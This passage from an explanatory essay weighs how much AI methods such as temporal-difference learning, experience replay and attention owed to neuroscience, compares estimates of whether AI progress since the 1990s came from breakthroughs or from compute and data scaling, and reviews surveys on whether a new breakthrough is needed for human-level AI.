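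Arthur Samuel's program for playing draughts had used a similar method in the 1950s. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the general version, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s, while they were also trying to explain how animals learn. For example, a dog that has learned to expect food after a bell can also learn to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if food never follows the light. A rule that learns only from the food can't explain this, but temporal-difference learning can, because it also learns from the rise in expected food when the bell sounds.

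Gershman doubts that the animal experiments led directly to the method. Sutton and Barto wrote about this kind of learning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same experiments, but only the later work used temporal-difference learning. In between, they gradually worked out the engineering problem. This shows that the experiments were not enough on their own, though they may still have been necessary, because they may have given Sutton and Barto the question.

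The match with the brain came later. Wolfram Schultz had recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons while the animals received juice, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the cells behaved like the error in the formula. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey has learned that a signal comes before it, the calculation goes like this:

| What happens | Reward | New prediction | Old prediction | Error | Dopamine cells |
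|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | fire more |
| The signal appears | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fire more |
| The expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | fire less |

One of neuroscience's most successful theories therefore came from AI. AI had borrowed from psychology, and biologists had contributed very little to the method before 1997.

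### Experience replay

A program that plays a video game sees thousands of nearly identical moments in a row. If it learns from them in order, it adjusts too much to the latest ones and can lose what it learned earlier. Experience replay avoids this by storing past moments and training on a random selection of them. DeepMind used it in a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score.

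Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory directly inspired this method. According to one theory, the hippocampus quickly stores single events and replays them during sleep or rest, so that the cortex can learn from them slowly without losing older knowledge. The researchers call DeepMind's store of past moments "a very primitive hippocampus".

This may well describe what DeepMind's team had in mind, and neuroscience may have encouraged them to use replay, but the method is older than the theory they cite. Long-Ji Lin, a student working on robot learning, published experience replay in 1992, three years before the theory about the hippocampus and the cortex appeared. His reason was practical, since experience is hard for a robot to collect and using each piece only once wastes it.

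### Attention and the transformer

Large language models are built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. For each word, its main component, called attention, scores how relevant the other words are, turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. Training sets the weights that produce the scores. In the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", suppose the network scores "animal" 2 and "street" 0 for their relevance to "it". If we ignore the other words, the shares are e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or 88%, for "animal" and 12% for "street".

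The name "attention" suggests a borrowing from psychology, which is partly right. Hassabis and colleagues describe earlier networks that processed an image in a series of glimpses, as people and monkeys do. But the transformer comes more directly from work on translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let a network refer back to the original words as it translated, so that it didn't have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. Bahdanau later said that he had been thinking of how his own eyes moved between two texts in school translation exercises, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing.

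An engineer who notices how he translates is observing human behavior, but he isn't doing brain research. The Google team then removed the older parts of the network, which read words one after another, so that computers could process all the words in a sentence at once during training. According to *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023), cognitive science originally inspired attention methods, but the transformer's version was not meant to be "even loosely neuro-inspired". It also has no real equivalent of a loud noise grabbing someone's attention. *Understanding Attention* (2020) found the relationship between attention in brains and in artificial networks unclear, and noted that brain scientists no longer think of attention as a single mechanism.

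### How large is the debt?

Hassabis and colleagues gave several more examples, including dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network doesn't rely too much on any of them. They trace it to the randomness of real neurons. Its inventors also compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and so favours genes that work well with many others. Both comparisons may have helped, but neither shows that anyone needed to know about neurons to think of dropout.

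Some other borrowings were more deliberate. DeepMind built a network with a separate memory that it could read and write, following psychologists' accounts of working memory. It also found a way for a network to learn a new task while protecting the connections that matter most to an old one. This was based partly on evidence that some of the brain's connections become harder to change. Both methods worked on the tasks they were designed for, such as finding routes on an underground map or learning several games in turn, but neither became a standard part of large language models.

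The review, published a month after the transformer paper, predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" in closing the gap between machines and people. Later that year Tomaso Poggio, who ran a large research programme on brains and machines at MIT, told an MIT Technology Review conference that he expected the next breakthroughs in AI to come from neuroscience. The next big advances came mostly from transformers and much larger training runs, which counts against both predictions, although neither had a deadline.

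Gershman gives a more general reason to doubt that engineers can simply copy designs from the brain. A neuroscientist can't find a principle in recordings without already having some idea of what kind to look for, and many of those ideas came from outside neuroscience. Neuroscientists borrowed information theory from communications engineering, for example. Jonas and Kording had nearly perfect data on a computer chip and still couldn't work out how it operates, which supports Gershman's argument.

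Gershman accepts that inspiration is always loose, because nobody can copy everything, but he thinks this makes the claim of inspiration nearly empty unless somebody can say which details to copy and why. His point is fair for attention and dropout, but less so for the neocognitron, because Fukushima chose particular details and built them in.

Citation studies give some idea of how much brain and mind research AI researchers read. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracked AI's references from 1950 onwards and found that modern AI papers cite mathematics and computer science most. New Savanna's *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology [empirical evidence]* (2024) describes their chart, in which AI's citations of psychology peaked in the mid-1960s, long before neural networks became dominant, and fell steadily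 until 1990. A reader of the blog replied that books about aircraft probably mentioned birds less often after the Wright brothers.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, studied about 77,000 papers on programs that process language. The share of these papers' citations that went to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, 7.6% of citations went to linguistics and 2.6% to psychology. Psychology's share of the citations outside computer science grew, but Wahle and colleagues think this was probably because programs were being used to study behaviour and emotion.

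These figures can't measure older borrowing from brain research, because someone who improves a convolutional network cites recent networks rather than Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. The figures are better evidence about new borrowing, and they suggest that the people who built language models did not rely much on recent research about the mind.

### What did experts expect?

In 2012 and 2013, just as neural networks were starting to win competitions, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as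 a typical person, and asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it. People could choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Procedures discovered through computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
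| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

There were eight more options, including that no method would ever contribute, which 17.8% chose. An integrated cognitive architecture is a single program that combines memory, reasoning, perception and other abilities according to a theory of how the parts of the mind work together.

Large language models came mainly from three of these approaches: neural networks, hardware and data. Each got somewhat less support than cognitive science or neuroscience, but the differences were small. Only about four more people chose neuroscience than neural networks, so the experts were more undecided than badly wrong. They also disagreed with each other. Nearly half of the general-AI group chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did.

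Only about a third of respondents chose unknown methods, but this doesn't necessarily contradict McCarthy's claim that most researchers expected new fundamental ideas. The question was about what might contribute the most, so a respondent could have thought a new idea was necessary and expected it to come from one of the named fields. Müller and Bostrom called the list an eclectic mix and attached little importance to the particular options. They included the question partly to get people thinking before asking them to estimate dates.

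### Trained networks that resemble brains

In the 2010s researchers began to notice that some networks resembled brains after training, although their designers had not used brain recordings. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and his colleagues showed thousands of pictures to monkeys with electrodes in their visual cortex. A network trained only to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variation in how cells responded in the final stage of the monkeys' object-recognition pathway.

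In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues did something similar with 43 language models and recordings of people reading or listening. In the largest set of recordings, people lay in a scanner and read 627 sentences. The procedure went like this:

1. Give each sentence to a language model and record the activity of its units.
2. Use about 80% of the sentences to find the weighted sum of the units that best matches the activity in each part of the brain.
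3. Use the same weights to predict the brain's response to the remaining 20%.
4. Compare the result with the best score that anyone could expect, given the noise in the recordings.

In two of the three sets of recordings, the best model, a version of GPT-2, came close to that maximum. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of about 0.44. Chen and colleagues see results like these as a new use for neuroscience, which once guided the design of AI and can now be used to test how brain-like the finished systems are.

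The match is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-2 has far more units than there were sentences, so a weighted sum of them has many ways to fit the recordings. Networks with random, untrained weights also predicted some of the activity. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and his colleagues reanalysed the recordings and found that sentences from the same passage could appear in both the 80% and the 20%. This was a flaw because brain activity at nearby moments tends to be similar. A trivial model based only on which sentences were close together in time did better than the language models.

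Even a perfect match would not show that anyone needed brain research to build the network. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from the web, and the comparison with brains came two years later. Two systems can become alike because they face the same problem. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast, and a shipbuilder could find a similar shape by testing models in a tank without seeing either animal.

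Hassabis and colleagues suggested a more modest use for such similarities. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm that engineers already have, that algorithm is probably worth more effort. Gershman agrees that such a match can be a useful clue, though a brain and a good machine don't have to work the same way.

A better test of the brain's usefulness is to make a network more like a brain and see whether it improves. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and their colleagues did this by putting a model of the first stage of the visual cortex in front of ordinary image networks. The networks became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to a picture, but slightly less accurate on normal pictures. Brain research did help here, though on a fairly narrow problem.

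### NeuroAI

Some researchers think AI has borrowed too little. In 2023 Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues called for a large research effort they named NeuroAI. Like Brooks, they argued that moving around and coping with an unpredictable world are the hard parts of intelligence, and that animals still do both much better than machines. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares an artificial animal with the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam.

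As of late 2026, no artificial animal is known to have passed a test like that. The closest work is probably the virtual rat that Diego Aldarondo and his colleagues published in 2024. They trained a network to make a simulated rat's body imitate the movements of real rats on film. The network's activity predicted activity in the real rats' brains better than measurements of their movements did. The result is useful to neuroscientists, but the team used existing AI methods, so AI again influenced neuroscience rather than the reverse.

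Zador's group has tried to borrow from the genome, which is far too small to list every connection in the brain. In a 2024 paper, the group trained a small network to generate the starting weights of a much larger one. Even when the small network was hundreds of times more compact, the large one could recognise handwritten digits fairly well before any training of its own. This shows that a short set of instructions can produce useful inborn abilities, but only on simple tasks that ordinary networks already did well.

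### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta to study the cortex. He thinks each of the cortex's roughly 150,000 columns learns its own models of objects by tracking where on each object it is sensing. In his theory, when someone holds a cup, the columns for different fingers each feel a different part and "vote" on what the object is. Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 to build machines on this principle, and the project later became an independent non-profit.

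The project's program is called Monty, after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who first argued that columns all over the cortex work in a similar way. Monty moves a small sensor over an object and stores what it finds at each position. In 2025 the team reported tests on 77 household objects, mostly in simulation. Monty recognised them at new angles, learned from a few views, and kept its knowledge of earlier objects as it learned new ones. A standard vision transformer forgot many of the earlier ones when trained the same way.

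These are real strengths, and forgetting is a well-known problem for neural networks. But the team chose tests that suit a program designed to explore rigid objects in three dimensions. Monty doesn't read, write or do mathematics, so there is no reason yet to think the same principle would lead to the full range of human intellectual work. Hawkins believes it would, because he thinks the cortex handles ideas the same way it handles physical objects such as cups, but this hypothesis is still unproven for both people and machines.

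### Built-in rewards

Adam Marblestone and Steven Byrnes think AI has neglected a different part of the brain. Marblestone, a neuroscientist, argued in a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording that the brain trains itself toward many goals, which vary from area to area and change as a child grows up. A language model first learns from a single goal, predicting the next word. In a late 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone suggested that the brain's built-in goals may be an important part of why people learn so much from so little experience.

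Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has set out a more detailed version since 2022. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing nothing useful, and a steering part in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes mostly build. The steering part supplies hunger, pain, curiosity and perhaps the wish for other people's approval. Take the fear of spiders:

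1. A simple inborn circuit reacts to small, scuttling shapes.
2. The learning part learns to predict this reaction from everything else the person sees, hears and thinks.
3. The person then becomes frightened when somebody says "there's a spider on your back", although no gene could contain a description of that sentence.

This explains how a small genome could influence complicated adult thoughts. It also fits the atlas of the mouse brain, which shows that much of the variety in cell types is in older regions beneath the cortex. But the evidence is indirect, because those cell types could be doing many other things, such as controlling breathing and body temperature.

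Neither Marblestone nor Byrnes seems to have published a working AI system that tests the idea, so its performance can't be compared with that of other methods. Marblestone's organisation has supported cheaper ways to map brains, which might eventually reveal the steering circuits. Byrnes is mainly interested in safety. He wants to know which signals make people care about each other, in case somebody builds a machine that learns the way the brain does.

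Companies that train language models already use rewards for more than predicting text, such as people's ratings of answers and automatic checks on mathematics and computer code. They designed these rewards without studying the hypothalamus. Brain research could still lead to better ones, especially if machines have to learn for years without a person to score their work. But much of the steering part of the brain exists to keep an animal alive and help it reproduce, and it is unclear how much of this part a machine would need to do intellectual work.

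## Did AI advance after the 1990s by breakthroughs or by small steps?

In 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI advanced through a few big insights or many small ones, but neither could measure how much an insight contributed. Researchers can now estimate this for neural networks. Their estimates differ widely, but we can use them to check at least part of the argument.

### Effective compute

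The usual method is to measure how much computation an idea saves. Developers call the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network its training compute. A technique that gets the same result with half the operations improves efficiency by a factor of 2. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a company uses 10²⁴ operations and techniques 50 times as efficient as the old ones, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is what the old techniques would have needed for the same result.

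Because these factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit using logarithms. Suppose techniques improve 10,000-fold over ten years and one idea contributes a factor of 100. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 10,000 is 4, so that idea supplied half the gain. The other half could have come from one more idea of the same size, or from about seven small improvements that each halved the computation needed. Progress is lumpy if a few ideas supply most of the gain measured this way.

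This measure assumes that more computation could replace any idea. If McCarthy was right that faster computers alone would never produce certain abilities, the missing idea would have no finite value on this measure.

### Scaling laws

The simplest scaling laws relate a network's error to its training compute alone:

L = E + k ÷ Cᵃ

Here L is the network's average error in predicting text, and C is its training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find k and a by training networks of several sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

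*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used 1.9 for the minimum error, E, and found that the exponent a was 0.093 for small transformers. A small transformer with an error of 3.9 is 2.0 above the minimum, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this gap by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81.

| Compute | Error above the minimum | Total error |
|---|---|---|
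| Starting amount | 2.00 | 3.90 |
| 10 times | 1.61 | 3.51 |
| 100 times | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 times | 1.05 | 2.95 |

Halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute, but the improvement is predictable and requires no new ideas. That makes it the kind of incremental progress Moravec expected.

However, the curve describes only one method. If somebody invents a better kind of network, k or a will change, and nobody could have predicted the change by extending the old curve. Smooth curves therefore support the incremental view only while the method stays the same.

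### AlexNet

By 2008 many researchers had abandoned neural networks for other methods. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how a team at Princeton led by Fei-Fei Li was meanwhile building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, far larger than any before it. The annual ImageNet competition tested how well programs could label such images.

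AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, was a convolutional network trained with backpropagation, so its main techniques were more than twenty years old. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million weights and was trained on about 1.3 million images using graphics cards. LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network had about 10,000 weights and was trained on about 7,000 images. AlexNet also used newer techniques, such as dropout and rectified linear units, but it would have been impossible without the extra hardware and data.

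The best programs mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% the next year. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and fell by 9.4 in the second, which was nearly four years' progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore puts AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend, or four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. Two earlier competitions are too few to show which trend is right. AlexNet's big improvement in performance came more from its scale than from new ideas.

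Small improvements in technique mattered too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Andrej Karpathy cut the error rate of LeCun's 1989 network by 60% using modern training techniques, without enlarging it. The paper also cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019.

### The transformer

Before the transformer, the leading networks for language were mostly LSTMs, a 1997 design that processes words in order and keeps a running memory of them. The 2017 transformer combined attention, introduced in 2014, with several other recent techniques and dropped the word-by-word processing.

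Ho and colleagues compared published results from many different models and estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 7, with a range of 3 to 46. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs themselves, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower one. They extended the curves to estimate an advantage of 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs and 352-fold at the scale of 2023's.

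One invention can therefore look like many. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one on a small computer, but every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes its advantage ten times larger. Its advantage is tenfold after the first increase and a hundredfold after the second. Anyone who keeps comparing new systems with the old method will see algorithms steadily improve, although nobody has invented anything since. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that people may have mistaken the growing advantage of one improvement for a series of new ones.

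The answer can therefore depend on the comparison chosen. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The transformers' algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but show no improvement after an initial twofold gain when measured against ordinary transformers.

### Large-scale pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large amount of general text before adapting it to particular tasks. Bengio and his colleagues had trained a neural network to predict the next word by 2003, so this idea was old as well. OpenAI applied pretraining to transformers in 2018 and then built much larger ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

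Ho and colleagues estimated how much each change contributed to an improvement by averaging its effect over every possible order of the changes. Of the improvement from an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-3, they attribute about 57% to larger networks, 36% to more data and only 7% to better efficiency. By this measure, pretraining advanced almost entirely through scaling up networks and data.

But the measure is prediction error, which doesn't show why GPT-3 surprised people. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, while most researchers had been training a separate network for each task. The training method was familiar, but it was an important discovery that learning to predict text would teach a network so much else.

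### Training models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to work through problems in steps. To train such a model, developers have it attempt many problems and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. A basic method for adjusting a network to favor rewarded actions dates from 1992, and researchers had been asking language models to write out their steps since about 2022.

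Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) used the rise in ordinary GPT models' scores with compute to estimate the gain from reasoning training. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, the gain was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute, with a range from 1 to 100, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

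About half of this gain seems to come from the training and half from thinking for longer before answering. Thinking for longer takes more computation, because a model may write 10 to 20 times as much text. Models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, including one that involved guessing where a photograph was taken.

Reasoning training also depended on earlier progress in pretraining. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it became practical partly because pretrained models were good enough to get some answers right, which gave the training something to reward. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports controlled experiments on mathematics in which reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use reasoning patterns they had already learned in pretraining. It improved some of those patterns but did not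 produce new ones. The experiments covered only one field, and larger training runs might behave differently.

Reasoning training began as a new use of old ideas, and companies then scaled it up. It was probably the cheapest large improvement of the four. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. He added that companies were already working to spend hundreds of millions or billions.

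### How researchers divide the credit

Ho and colleagues made the best-known early estimate. They collected results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which each year's techniques made better use of weights and data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, though the halving time could have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

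At that rate, better techniques between 2014 and 2023 had about the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it supplied about 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale (6 of 10.3 orders of magnitude). Estimated directly from the models' performance, scaling's share of the gains was between 60% and 95%.

The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending a trend, and nobody has seen it in a single comparison. The effects of better techniques and bigger computers are hard to separate because companies usually adopted them at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to separate them by comparing models of different sizes that a company trained with the same recipe. But Ho and colleagues assume in their model that everyone had equally good techniques at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill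 has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated yearly rate as much as nine times slower, an objection that Ho called potentially "devastating".

Gundlach and colleagues measured the individual improvements behind such totals by removing recent techniques from a small transformer one at a time and recording how much more compute it then needed. Most techniques saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so at small scale the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

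They then estimated that the improvements gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023's training runs. The second row of their result concerns a correction to the scaling laws. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised using extra compute mostly for larger networks, but in 2022 a DeepMind team found that data should grow as fast as network size.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
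|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller improvements, including an estimate from other studies | 2.6-fold | 12% |

On these figures, algorithms advanced mostly in large steps, with two changes supplying 88% of the progress. The evidence for the exact shares is fairly weak, though. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that applying the results to the scale of 2023 means extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. But the two changes still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves by 25%.

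The table also lists the transformer as one idea. Someone who sees it as attention plus several other techniques could divide the 72% among them and find that progress was much less lumpy. Measuring compute can't settle how many ideas an invention contains, which was a large part of Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement.

Much of the progress usually credited to algorithms may have come from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public training recipes and text collections. Between 2019 and 2025, better text produced a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. A typical collection in 2019 contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were using programs to choose useful pages from the whole web. Improving the text was incremental work, though it required much less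 human effort per fact than Cyc.

The result doesn't rule out a large role for the transformer, because Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. They also warn that the result doesn't prove better recipes hardly mattered. They think the main value of many recipes was making it possible to do enormous training runs without breakdowns, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure.

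Other estimates use different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at how fast prices fell for openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of tasks that models can complete. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI.

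| Source of the estimate | What it is based on | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on fairly easy tests | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to large scale | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Errors of published language models | about 2.8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | about 3-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | about 3.5-fold |
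| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match a score | about 60-fold |

Some of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Catching up is easier than being first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers. Small models also miss gains that appear only at large scale. But much of the spread is real uncertainty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three estimates agree closely, with the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months. The highest and lowest figures in the table are still very far apart, so no single estimate deserves much weight.

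### Results that depend on the measure

A new idea may be hard to see in an index that combines many tests. If an index averages ten equally important skills and an invention doubles one of them, the index rises by only 10%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses similar reasoning to explain why large jumps are rare in fields where many people work on separate parts of a problem, though it makes an exception for changes big enough to create a new set of problems.

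Reasoning training produced large jumps in mathematical performance, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports only a faster rise in a general index, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, but companies were also changing other things. Someone who saw only the index could easily conclude that AI had sped up without a new idea.

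A single test can also mislead people in the opposite direction, by making gradual progress look sudden. Suppose each problem on a test takes ten steps, and a model must get every step right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models were effects of this kind of scoring.

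The split between compute and ideas also varies by task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster professionals worked with newer models, and attributed 56% of the improvement to compute and 44% to everything else. That 44% is higher than most of the range Ho and colleagues found for ideas. For the highest-scoring models, however, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from better techniques.

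Counting records is one way to try to avoid the problem. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined 10,439 AI programs competing on 385 tasks, along with eight other kinds of competition and research. Records came in bursts separated by long periods without any, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take.

The proposed explanation for these bursts of records makes them poor evidence of breakthroughs. In the model, an attempt either replaces every part of a solution at random or tries to improve one part of the best solution so far. After improving one part, people move on to a part that has had less work, where another improvement is easier to find, so records come in clusters. The main predictions hold for any mix of these two kinds of attempt that includes some small refinements, even if it includes nothing else.

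### Which 1990s expectations fit the record?

Moravec's emphasis on hardware has held up best. Most estimates attribute at least half of the progress to compute, and some of the remaining gains appear only with enough compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms have no effect until computers are large enough. The transformer was a less extreme case, but it still helped much more on large computers than on small ones. Moravec's expectation that ideas would arrive on schedule by themselves has less support, because we can't tell from the record what would have happened without the transformer.

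McCarthy's belief that old computers would have been fast enough now looks much weaker. Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale from all the improvements since 2012. The ideas people found mostly helped those with large computers, though McCarthy could still say that nobody has found the right idea. His expectation that new ideas would matter fits the record better than his view that the field was short of ideas rather than computing power.

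Hanson was right that some big advances had to wait for hardware, and the work on training data resembles the accumulation of small improvements he described. But he didn't expect any single advance to make programs ten times as productive. Compute savings are an imperfect measure of productivity, but the transformer cut the compute needed by more than a factor of ten at large scale, and reasoning training came close to that on some tests.

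Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few big wins fits the estimates for algorithms rather well, but fits much less well once data and compute are included. The scaling results may also help explain why his list of big wins did not single out neural networks. An idea whose advantage grows with compute can look ordinary on computers as small as those available in 1998.

The transformer may not have been indispensable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows 352-fold in about 3.6 years. If the 352-fold estimate is right and LSTMs could have used the extra compute, they would have matched the prediction errors of 2023's transformers a few years later. The transformer would then have been a very valuable shortcut rather than a breakthrough in the strict sense.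 But an LSTM has to process words in order, so its training is hard to spread across thousands of chips. Without a way around that, researchers might not have been able to train a large enough LSTM, and the transformer, or something like it, would have been necessary.

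## Is a breakthrough still needed to reach human level?

In 2007 McCarthy claimed, without citing a survey, that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey that asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

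The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Rodney Brooks. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded. About 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and roughly a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, but only 31% chose embodied AI, which means robots and other machines that act in the world.

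TechSpot treated the 76% as a share of all 475 people, which would be 361. If as many people answered the AGI questions as answered those on reasoning, the real number was about 199. If only as many answered them as answered those on embodied AI, it was about 112. People who chose to answer questions about AGI may also have had stronger opinions about it than their colleagues.

### What counts as a current approach?

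TechSpot took the AAAI question to be about adding computing power and data to existing models. On that reading, training models to reason was a new approach. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defined current methods more broadly, as all the techniques people already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas". Under that definition, reasoning training would count as a current method because it relies on reinforcement learning, which is decades old. Agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, would also count.

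Two researchers could therefore have expected the same future and given opposite answers. If both thought in early 2025 that reasoning training and agents would lead to AGI, the one who considered these current approaches would have answered "likely", and the one who considered them new would have answered "unlikely". The survey is good evidence that few academics expected larger versions of the same models to be enough, but much weaker evidence about whether they expected a breakthrough in the strict sense.

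AAAI also asked how much of a system would have to use symbolic techniques for it to reason as well as people, and 61.8% said at least half. Nobody has a standard way to measure that share. The panel listed as an open question whether human-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic AI.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had worked on AI papers a more direct question. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. For machines that far surpass the best human experts, the share who wanted a breakthrough rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

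The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between 76% and 52% doesn't show that opinion changed. Cybernews also surveyed only 103 people. Even if it had picked them at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 43% to 62%. Of the 103, 23 said that AGI already existed, but only 20 said that current methods were sufficient to reach it, so at least three people seem to have understood "AGI" or "current methods" in an unexpected way.

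### What do prominent researchers think is missing?

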